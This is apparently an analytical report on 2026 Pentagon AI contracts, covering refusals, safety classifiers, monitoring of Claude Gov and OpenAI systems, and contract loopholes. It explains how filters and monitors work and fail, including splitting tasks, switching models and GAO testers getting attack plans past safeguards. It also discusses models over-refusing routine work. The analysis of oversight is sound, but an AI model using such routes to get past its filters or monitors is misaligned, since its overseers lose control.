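Anthropic's claim that Claude Gov refuses less covers only the handling of classified material. A public model may refuse to work with a document because it has a secrecy marking, which would suggest a leak on the open internet. Training can teach a model to ignore the marking without making it more willing to plan an attack.

In the announcement, Anthropic did not give refusal rates or explain whether it retrained an existing Claude model or relied partly on instructions, although "custom" models "built" from customers' feedback probably involved some training. It said the models went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model but did not give the results. If those tests counted refusing a question about weapons as the right response, a model changed to refuse fewer such questions would have scored worse. Anthropic's statement is consistent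 with it having accepted the lower score, adjusted the standard, or never made that change.

Two other pieces of evidence suggest that Claude's refusals did not greatly hinder the military. Anthropic stated that, apart from the negotiations over usage terms, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, and this was undisputed in court. Claude also reportedly helped the military find targets in Iran, whereas the public version of ChatGPT refused to prioritize targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept. The comparison is loose because military software can break a job into small requests, so a model asked to pull coordinates out of a report may never receive a prompt that looks like targeting.

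Even less information is available about ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI calls it a custom version, and the Pentagon, in a press release quoted by Fortune (2026), promised a "familiar commercial experience" "tailored to warfighter needs". Neither description mentions refusals. The tasks OpenAI lists for it, such as summarizing policy, drafting procurement documents and preparing compliance checklists, would seldom lead to refusals.

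### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The most direct evidence of what the department wanted comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Through it, The Intercept and the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology obtained more than 400 pages about the contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Two of the documents contain a request that OpenAI minimize its model's refusals.

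An updated version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, expanded the 2025 prototype agreement. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the contract required OpenAI, among other things, to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The contract defined Mission Models as models designed for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates". It did not give a figure for "minimal" or identify the problems or the kinds of request that the models should stop refusing.

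OpenAI and the government both signed a separate paper on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. On its face, this means OpenAI accepted the clause. The reporters had also asked the department for executed contracts only, not drafts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft.

The reporters asked the government to confirm that the clause was in the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon replied that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to investigate.

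Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael's office, then said it might be a case of "wires crossing" between the released records and the real contract. He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure. He promised a full account of how it had passed through the department's records office and its lawyers, but later stopped replying. Some days after that, the Justice Department lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. No corrected version appears to have become public.

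OpenAI's denial was firmer. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the department proposed the wording, OpenAI rejected it, and the department removed it before anyone signed. Jacob Bliss, a Defense Department spokesperson, said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His statement is narrower because it does not cover contracts that later versions have replaced.

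Both sides agree that the department wanted the clause, or at least that its draft included it. Whether OpenAI accepted it is unresolved. The signed paper is strong evidence that OpenAI agreed to a version called P00003, but a draft and a final text can carry the same number, and sending out the wrong file is an ordinary clerical mistake. The lawyer's first answer counts against OpenAI's account, but the last supports it. None of the statements from officials, lawyers and the company spokesperson is sworn testimony. The executed P00003 would show whether OpenAI accepted the clause, but neither OpenAI nor the department has produced it.

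On February 27, OpenAI signed the next version of the deal, which allowed its models onto classified networks. It has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the department blacked out all the text underneath, so the definition may have stayed, changed or disappeared. The heading indicates that special models for national security were still part of the deal three weeks after the February 6 signing. OpenAI also promised that safety and alignment researchers with clearances would be "in the loop" for the classified work, but this doesn't show how often the models refuse.

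Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model". This may go too far, because the clause concerned refusals, and a model that rarely refuses can still run alongside classifiers and under contract limits. The clause is also compatible with OpenAI's public position, since a model that declined only mass domestic surveillance, control of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions would very rarely refuse in ordinary military use.

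The EdgeRunner results help explain the clause. GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's newest public models during the negotiations, refused 95% of the veterans' prompts. Even with a much lower refusal rate, it would still have refused many requests the veterans considered routine.

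## Filters that run beside the model and who operates them

A classifier may block a model's answers even if the model itself seldom refuses, as probably happened with Claude's blank replies in the EdgeRunner test. Retraining the model doesn't remove the classifier, so a developer that sells a less restrictive edition also has to decide what to do about its filters.

### What happens to a prompt

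When a user submits a prompt, the system sends it to both the model and the classifier. The classifier returns a score for how likely the text is to belong to a prohibited category, such as weapons design. Another classifier may score the model's answer before the user sees it. The system's operator sets a threshold and chooses what happens when a score exceeds it.

The mildest option is to log the classifier's score, which doesn't affect the user and is useful only if somebody reads the log. The system can also flag the prompt for human review, often after the user already has the answer. The third option is to block the prompt or the answer. Only blocking prevents a prohibited use before it happens, but it also stops legitimate work when the classifier misjudges it.

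Anthropic controls every step on its public service. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* reproduces the policy under which Anthropic's staff monitor use, block or modify answers, and throttle or suspend accounts. Anthropic also updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. If users find a new way to disguise a request, the company can study the attempts and retrain the classifier to catch them.

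On an air-gapped network, different organizations may handle different parts of a filter's operation. A cloud host might run the filter while the department keeps the records, leaving the developer unable to read the filter's scores or act on them.

Even full control does not make the safeguards reliable. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, developed detailed attack plans despite the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The finding covers safeguards in general, so it does not distinguish failures of filters from failures of trained refusals.

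### Why flags need reviewers

Suppose a military network handles 100,000 prompts a day, 10 of which ask for something prohibited. Its classifier flags 90% of the prohibited prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted ones. These numbers are invented, but the daily volume is realistic, since GenAI.mil handled "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, or more than 100,000 a day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
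|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited prompts | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Permitted prompts | about 500 | about 99,490 | 99,990 |

The classifier labels more than 99% of prompts correctly, but fewer than 2% of the prompts it flags are prohibited. Permitted prompts outnumber prohibited ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Someone has to separate the nine real cases from the 500 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing the day's flags would take about 42 hours, the full working day of more than five people. All of them would need clearances and enough knowledge of military operations to recognize an unlawful request. Blocking every flagged prompt would require no reviewers but would stop about 500 legitimate requests a day. If the system only logged the flagged prompts, the real cases would remain mixed in with the false alarms.

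An operator could reduce the work by having a second classifier check the flagged prompts. If that classifier discarded nine in ten of the false flags and kept nine in ten of the correct ones, about 50 false and 8 correct flags would remain, which one person could review in a day. But this works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If neither can tell whether a court has approved a search, the second adds little. Reviewers could also group the flags by user, because nine flags from one account are stronger evidence of misuse than nine from different people.

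### Claude Gov's risk scores

Claude Gov's monitor logs a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. No party disputed before the US District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic also cannot view the department's prompts.

The judge did not say who can read the scores. The monitor must store them on a system that the government or one of its contractors controls, so the department or a platform partner presumably has access. Nothing in the order indicates that anyone reviews them. It is also unclear what the monitor treats as risky. The terms for the department's partners permitted offensive cyber operations, so a monitor that followed Anthropic's public rules would give high scores to a lot of permitted work.

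In March 2026, *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gave a different description. He wrote that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis, and that Anthropic's forward-deployed engineers, who work at the customer's site, could monitor queries. Mowshowitz was confident of this, but he relied partly on private sources and conceded, when describing the contract negotiations, that those sources might be wrong or lying about some details.

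The two accounts overlap a little. A stored risk score is a kind of flag for later analysis, provided someone does that analysis. A cleared engineer sitting beside a user might also see a query that never reaches Anthropic's offices, although this is hard to reconcile with the finding that Anthropic cannot view prompts. The accounts conflict on blocking, unless Mowshowitz was describing an earlier setup or a filter other than the monitor in the court record.

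The court's account deserves more weight because the government had a strong reason to challenge it. The Defense Department had justified the supply chain risk designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. Evidence that engineers read queries, or that a filter could block them, would have supported that argument. But the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence, and it backed away from its claim about backdoor access.

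Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since the less access it had to Claude Gov, the weaker the case for the designation. "Undisputed" means only that neither side contested the evidence, and the judge did not inspect the software. Still, a fact that goes unchallenged in a lawsuit between hostile parties is better established than one from unnamed sources.

### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI described a more ambitious arrangement on February 28, 2026, the day after signing its agreement for classified networks. The models would run only in the cloud, and OpenAI would run the safety stack and update its classifiers. It would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government use the system, alongside cleared safety researchers.

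OpenAI contrasted this with other developers, which it said had "reduced or removed" their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic already had its own classifiers and engineers in place. The court record supports OpenAI on filters, because Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything. But Anthropic had not removed its safeguards, since Claude Gov still had trained refusals.

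The comparison was also between a working product and a planned one. Mowshowitz noted in March that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks. OpenAI has since become one of the department's main suppliers, but no public record describes how its filters have performed there.

The contract may specify who reads the classifiers' results. The Intercept obtained the February 27 amendment, but the government had blacked out all the text in the section headed "System Oversight". Under the readable part, the engineers are to help government employees install and use the system, and the military can send the engineers to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

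An engineer whose job is to make the product useful to a unit, not to review flags, may learn a lot about how the unit uses it but is awkwardly placed to report what they learn. OpenAI's safety researchers would be better placed to do so, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many there are, whether they can read prompts, or whom they would tell about a violation.

### Whether OpenAI can verify its limits

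OpenAI claims that its design will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. Even behind an air gap, a classifier can run in the same classified data center as the model, and OpenAI employees with the right clearances can read its results there. But the prompts may not contain enough information to reveal a violation, which is a harder problem than the air gap.

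Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a leaked memo that these filters often do not work. According to The Decoder, he reasoned that a model has no information about whether a human is in the loop, or whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans or foreigners. For example, a request to rank ten vehicles by military importance looks the same to the model, and to a classifier that reads the same text, whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will pass it straight to a weapon.

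Amodei wrote in a memo that such safeguards are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The figures were his general impression, and he wrote them within hours of Anthropic losing its government business to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that even people sympathetic to the company criticized the memo, and Amodei apologized. However, his technical argument doesn't depend on his motives, and it applies equally to Claude Gov's risk scores.

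OpenAI could reply that its safeguards need not judge each prompt in isolation. The software could label each request with the unit that sent it, the database it drew on and whether a person must approve the result. A classifier could look for patterns across thousands of requests, such as the same question repeated for every resident of a city. The engineers on site could also learn how the department built a system and notice if no human approves its output.

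These measures would help, but most depend on the department's cooperation. The department or its integrator would supply the labels, and the department would decide which systems the engineers see. OpenAI would therefore be checking the department's conduct partly with the department's own information, which is not independent verification in the ordinary sense.

Catching some violations is also easier than showing that there are none. In the invented example, nine correct flags would prove that someone had made prohibited requests, but a day without correct flags would be weak evidence that no one had, because prohibited use that looks like routine work gets a low score. OpenAI's design could plausibly expose careless or repeated violations, but the published details do not show that it can verify compliance with the company's limits.

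### Drones and the cloud

OpenAI also said that its models "cannot" power autonomous weapons under the agreement, mainly because it does not put them on edge devices. An edge device is a computer located where the work happens, such as on board a drone. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon needs to run the model on board.

Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon that relied on a model in a distant data center would not work without its connection, which an enemy could easily cut. Frontier models also need far more computing power than a small drone can carry. A drone designed to keep attacking after it loses contact would therefore carry smaller, specialized software.

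Anthropic rejects the premise, according to reporting in The Atlantic that Transformer cites. The magazine described the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient", because networks that include cloud data centers can now coordinate drones on the battlefield. The drones may be able to survive without a connection, but the military has good reason to keep them connected to the most powerful models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks OpenAI's cloud-only condition makes no difference, because the models would run in the cloud anyway.

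Much of an autonomous attack also happens before the drone acts. Transformer quotes the journalist Hayden Field, who pointed out that most decisions leading up to a strike involve powerful algorithms in the cloud, even if a local machine makes the final one. A model in a data center could analyze the surveillance, pick the targets and assign a drone to each, and the drones' own software could do the rest. If no person reviewed the list of targets, the attack would be autonomous in every way that matters to critics, even though the model never left the data center.

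The Pentagon ran a $100 million prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. Google withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The report doesn't describe where the contestants' models would run, but a language model could run in a command post or data center and turn a commander's spoken order into instructions for drones with simpler software.

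OpenAI could fairly answer that its contract and safety stack also restrict such uses, and that it never relied on the cloud condition alone, but then preventing those uses depends mostly on the other safeguards. Keeping models off drones does prevent one kind of weapon, in which the frontier model flies the drone and chooses targets without a connection. It also keeps every prompt where a classifier can run and a person can review the result, which would be much harder on a drone over a battlefield.

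Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote *Directive 3000.09*, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* summarizes his view that the real risk comes less from killer drones than from "generals over-trusting their dashboards". A dashboard can use a cloud model without breaching OpenAI's condition, while a human remains formally in charge.

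### Blocking a request that the contract allows

OpenAI's agreement lets the department use its models "for all lawful purposes", and OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. These two terms conflict if the filter blocks a lawful request.

Mowshowitz reports that the negotiators cared so much about the wording because of a belief that an any-lawful-use term would make it illegal to build a filter that deliberately refuses lawful and otherwise safe requests. On this view, a supplier that promises a customer every lawful use and then knowingly blocks some has failed to deliver what it sold. Mowshowitz does not vouch for this reading of the law.

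The opposing view is that permission to use a product does not guarantee that it will carry out every request. OpenAI's published clause also makes the department's use subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which might include OpenAI's filters. And if the contract gives OpenAI full discretion, the department accepted by signing it that some requests might be blocked. OpenAI has not published the passage that grants this discretion, so outsiders cannot tell how the two terms fit together.

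Accidental blocks are easier to defend than deliberate ones, because every filter makes mistakes. But a developer that sets a threshold knowing it will block about 500 permitted prompts a day, as in the invented example, has accepted those blocks even though it did not choose any particular one. Users cannot tell whether a block was accidental or deliberate.

OpenAI has a stronger case for blocking a request when the contract itself prohibits the use. On March 2 it announced added contract language prohibiting the deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially purchased personal data. A filter that blocks such requests would enforce the agreement, but someone still has to decide which requests qualify. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tested the wording by playing an "evil" department lawyer. He suggested the query "Who in Tulsa had a Samsung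 phone around 41st Street on March 2nd?" and argued that a one-off search of purchased data might not count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring.

If OpenAI disagreed, the choice between blocking and flagging would decide whose reading of the contract applied during the dispute. If the filter blocked the query, OpenAI's reading would take effect at once and the department would have to complain. If the filter only flagged it, the department would already have its answer by the time OpenAI could object, and OpenAI would object only if one of its reviewers noticed the flag.

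Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department, according to undisputed evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A filter that blocks lawful requests is very close to a veto. Mowshowitz understood from several sources that OpenAI expected the department to respect its filter's refusals, but he found others deeply skeptical.

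Department users with access to several models can also get around a strict filter by trying a blocked request on another model. Maven's users have had both ChatGPT and Grok, and Michael told Vincent and other reporters that each suits different missions. In practice, the least restrictive filter may determine which requests get through.

### Safety settings in Google's and xAI's agreements

Google signed its classified agreement on April 27, 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed that Google had amended its Pentagon contract and would provide API access, which lets the department's own software send prompts to the model. The spokesperson's reported comments did not cover filters.

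Google's classified AI agreement with the Pentagon reportedly requires the company to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", as quoted by 9to5Google. It also reportedly denies Google any right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. These terms come from a single report by The Information, which cited a person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Many other outlets repeated that report, including Reuters in a story on the website of the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

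Some further support comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who wrote on X that the company "commits to modify safety filters at government request" (Fortune, 2026). Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and may have known its terms directly, but he could also have been relying on The Information's article. Google's public statement about the agreement neither confirmed nor denied the clause. The claim that Google must adjust its filters is credible, since it rests partly on quoted contract language, but neither party has confirmed it.

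The clause's practical effect is less certain. "Adjusting" could mean making a filter stricter as well as looser, and it is unclear from the reported wording whether Google must grant every request or has changed any setting so far. There is also a reasonable case for such a clause, since filters built for the public will make mistakes on military work, the department knows its own missions, and the developer may be the only one who knows how to retune the classifier.

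The objection to changing a filter at its user's request is that the filter is supposed to restrain that user. A filter that can be changed this way protects against rogue employees and accidents, but not against a decision by the Pentagon's leadership. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted Google's reported duty to make such changes with the "full discretion" that OpenAI claims over its own filters. If both accounts are accurate, the Pentagon is buying models for similar work under nearly opposite rules about who controls the filters.

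Even less is known about xAI. In February 2026, a defense official confirmed that the company had agreed to put Grok on classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard (Axios, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). No comparable report has emerged about whether xAI must adjust its filters or which filters run beside Grok on those systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would manage the risks. She cited reports that xAI may lack adequate safeguards and that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google searches. The leak raises concern about xAI's care with data, but it came from the public product and is not direct evidence about filters in a classified edition.

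The Intercept found no section like OpenAI's "System Oversight" in the Google and xAI contract documents that the government has released. But in September 2026 it was still waiting for the government to release the two companies' agreements for classified networks, which are the most likely to contain such a section.

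## What the government agrees not to do

Developers can enforce only the limits their customers accept, and military customers now accept fewer than they once did. Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept reports that Google dropped a similar ban, on surveillance and on technology meant to injure people, in 2025. Anthropic kept a restrictive public policy and wrote exceptions into it for government customers. The Defense Department then asked for a contract with no limits beyond those set by law.

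### Anthropic's exceptions

By January 2026, the usage policy accepted by the department's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. A commercial customer who used Claude to break into a computer network would have breached the contract, but a military unit doing the same to a foreign army's network might not have. The prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. The US District Court for the Northern District of California listed these terms among the undisputed facts. The department gave Anthropic its Top Secret clearance while the terms were in force.

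The bans on "mass" surveillance and autonomous warfare still allowed many military uses, such as surveillance of one suspect and weapons whose targets a person approves. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy. Anthropic has not published the full wording of either ban. Mowshowitz pointed out that domestic mass surveillance is not a standard term in American law, so outsiders cannot tell how many people a search must cover to count as "mass".

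Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data, doubts that such limits meant much. She told The Intercept that Anthropic and its competitors had all signed contracts in 2025 to refine their models for areas including "autonomous systems". But an autonomous system can be an unarmed supply truck, and Anthropic's ban covered lethal warfare, not research. The contract language and Amodei's statement both show that Anthropic was willing to work close to its own limit.

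### The any-lawful-use memorandum

The department first demanded unrestricted use in the fall of 2025, when it began discussing with Anthropic how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told the company to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in an AI strategy memorandum on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract within 180 days, by July 8. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

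Under Anthropic's terms, a military use had to be both legal and acceptable to the supplier. An any-lawful-use term removes the second condition. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. The Constitution and the laws of war still apply, so the term matters only for uses that are legal but that a supplier would refuse to support.

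Amodei gave an example of such conduct. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Under an any-lawful-use term, an analyst could use a model to combine those records into a profile of everyone in a city, if no other law forbade it. Anthropic intended its terms to prohibit this.

Hegseth's phrase "usage policy constraints" may cover more than contracts. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads it as including the refusals and filters that developers build into their systems. A usage policy is literally a document, but a model trained to decline whatever the policy forbids would obstruct the same lawful work. Hegseth showed little patience for obstacles, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

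Civilian agencies may get a similar rule. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, reported in March that the General Services Administration had drafted a clause for civilian contracts. The clause would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

### Why the talks with Anthropic failed

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the department, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, each for a different reason.

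On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. Scattered records about a person reveal little if nobody has time to assemble them, but a model can assemble them automatically for millions of people. In his emails, he also raised the technical concern that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

Amodei's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. In his public statement, Amodei acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

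The department said it objected to a supplier setting limits at all. In emails, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24. Three days later, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

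Michael also made a more practical complaint in March, writing that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration in the lawsuit, he traced this to a December 4 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

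Those two accounts are compatible. Anthropic may have meant the phone call as a way to relax a rule in an emergency, but an officer under attack would see it as having to wait for a company to answer the phone. There is no sign that such a call ever took place, and Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. President Trump announced the government-wide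 ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline.

By then the two sides may have been arguing over only a few phrases. Mowshowitz reports that Michael offered a promise of "appropriate human oversight", under which the department would keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" would let the department avoid the commitment by deciding that no override was appropriate. Late in the talks, the department was willing to drop most uses of the phrase, and Anthropic was willing to allow some work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law on electronic spying for intelligence purposes. But the department still insisted on analyzing large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans.

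Some of this comes from Mowshowitz's private sources, but it fits the court record. The record includes an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, saying he thought they were "very close". If Mowshowitz is right, the talks broke down largely over data that the government can already buy and search legally.

### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI published excerpts from its own agreement on February 28 and announced additions on March 2. The table separates wording that adds a limit from wording that repeats rules the department must already follow.

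| Subject | Key words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "for all lawful purposes" | Grants any lawful use |
| Oversight | "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Could add a limit, but the excerpt does not name the protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Restates existing rules |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Banned where the same rules require a person's approval | Restates existing rules |
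| Testing of autonomous systems | Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | Restates department policy, and may fix the 2023 version |
| Private information in intelligence work | Must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other authorities | Restates existing law |
| Monitoring of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | Adds little, since legal constraints already exist |
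| Domestic law enforcement | Banned except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws allow it | Restates existing law |
| Domestic surveillance (added March 2) | Not "intentionally used" for surveillance of Americans | Adds a limit if "surveillance" has its everyday meaning |
| Purchased data (added March 2) | "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" | Adds a limit that current law lacks |
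| Defense intelligence agencies (announced March 2) | Services to agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement | Adds a limit that a later agreement could lift |

Restating a law in a contract has some value because if the department broke the law, it would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. But restating a law places no new limits on what the department may do.

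OpenAI describes its red line on weapons as no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published clause bans that use only where some other rule requires human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every strike. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, later told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected the red line, without mentioning that the clause's ban is conditional. Unless the unpublished text goes further, he overstated what the contract says.

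Even an unconditional ban would leave room for argument about what it covered. Tan warned in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The March additions do more. Brad Carson, who played the "evil" department lawyer, thought they were an improvement if both sides acted in good faith, because intelligence agencies can currently analyze purchased data about Americans without restriction. He then looked for ways around the three main verbs in the clause, which Mowshowitz quotes in full.

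His lawyer starts with the word "surveillance". The clause refers to FISA, which defines surveillance roughly as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication. Searching location records that the government has already bought from a broker doesn't acquire such contents, so on this reading a ban on surveillance doesn't cover it.

"Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder for the lawyer to interpret because, as far as Carson recalls, they have no technical definition. He argues that both imply persistence and that tracking also needs a particular target. On his reading, a request to name everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York would be neither, because it has no target at the start and runs only once.

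The argument about surveillance is the weaker of the two. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", a narrower phrase than the one in OpenAI's contract. The March text also expressly covers purchased data, and courts generally try to give every phrase in a contract some effect. The reference to purchased data would have no effect if searching that data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring.

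The argument about persistence is harder to answer. The clause clearly covers using purchased data to follow one American's phone for a month, but it is less clear whether it covers a single search that returns 500 names. If an analyst ran that search every morning, each one would look like a one-off, but together they would ordinarily count as monitoring. It is unclear from the excerpts whether searches should be judged singly or together.

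Carson's lawyer also liked the words "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit". A court might ask why the parties didn't write "this limitation prohibits" if they wanted a plain ban. This is a smaller point, since the wording would also count against the department if it later claimed a different understanding.

"Intentionally" may weaken the clause more than any of the verbs. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign smuggling network, and the answer includes the daily movements of 40 Americans whom nobody set out to watch. Tillipman argues that the word could negate the whole prohibition unless domestic surveillance is defined to include foreseeable side effects. A law firm consulted by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard was similarly concerned that the ban does not cover recklessness or negligence. OpenAI's wording therefore leaves out unintended collection, which Amodei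 had raised in his emails as one of the risks of Anthropic's own model.

The exclusion of defense intelligence agencies is useful but narrow, because it depends on who the user is rather than what they are doing. The agreement has a paragraph about intelligence activities, so the parties evidently expected other parts of the department to use the models for such activities. OpenAI has described the exclusion but has not published its wording.

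### Whether the contract freezes today's law

Many of the clauses refer to other rules, so they could weaken if those rules change. OpenAI says, however, that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so the department would have to meet current standards even if Congress or the Pentagon later relaxed them.

The published text gives little support for OpenAI's reading. It gives the date of a particular version only for Directive 3000.09. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both many times. "Applicable law" would normally mean whatever law applies when the department acts. Mowshowitz found that almost every legal opinion he saw rejected OpenAI's reading, although he could see a case for it in the reference to the directive.

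Even there, the date may offer less protection than OpenAI suggests. It appears in the sentence about testing autonomous systems, but the sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date, so that limit would probably change with the policy. If the directive were revised, the 2023 testing rules might still apply while the human-control requirement loosened.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. If the update relaxes the rules on human control, it will test OpenAI's claim in practice.

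OpenAI may have a stronger clause that it has not published. Tillipman says that without the full agreement, the public cannot assess how the freeze would work.

### Who interprets the words

Tech Policy Press asked how the administration could accept restrictions in OpenAI's contract that it had condemned in Anthropic's. Tillipman answers that the companies wanted similar limits but gave different people the power to interpret them. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the department interprets and applies, so an official who concludes that a search is lawful can run it immediately.

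OpenAI could object to a use of its models, but probably too late to prevent it. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money afterward. OpenAI's classified deal amends one of the 2025 prototype agreements, so it is probably an "other transaction", the flexible type of contract that Anthropic also had. Tillipman notes that the standard disputes law does not cover these, so a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Ending the contract would stop future use but would not undo anything the department had already done.

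Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to accept much of this. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees in March, according to Tillipman. Altman also held that OpenAI should not decide what the law allows and that it would refuse an unconstitutional order. Refusing such an order would require the company to interpret the Constitution, and Mowshowitz had trouble reconciling the two positions.

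The supplier's identity may have mattered as well as the wording. The California judge concluded, in a ruling that is still contested, that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it.

### What the other suppliers accepted

Google's April 2026 agreement permits use for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Its limits are known only from a report by The Information, quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Under the quoted clause, the system "is not intended" and "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

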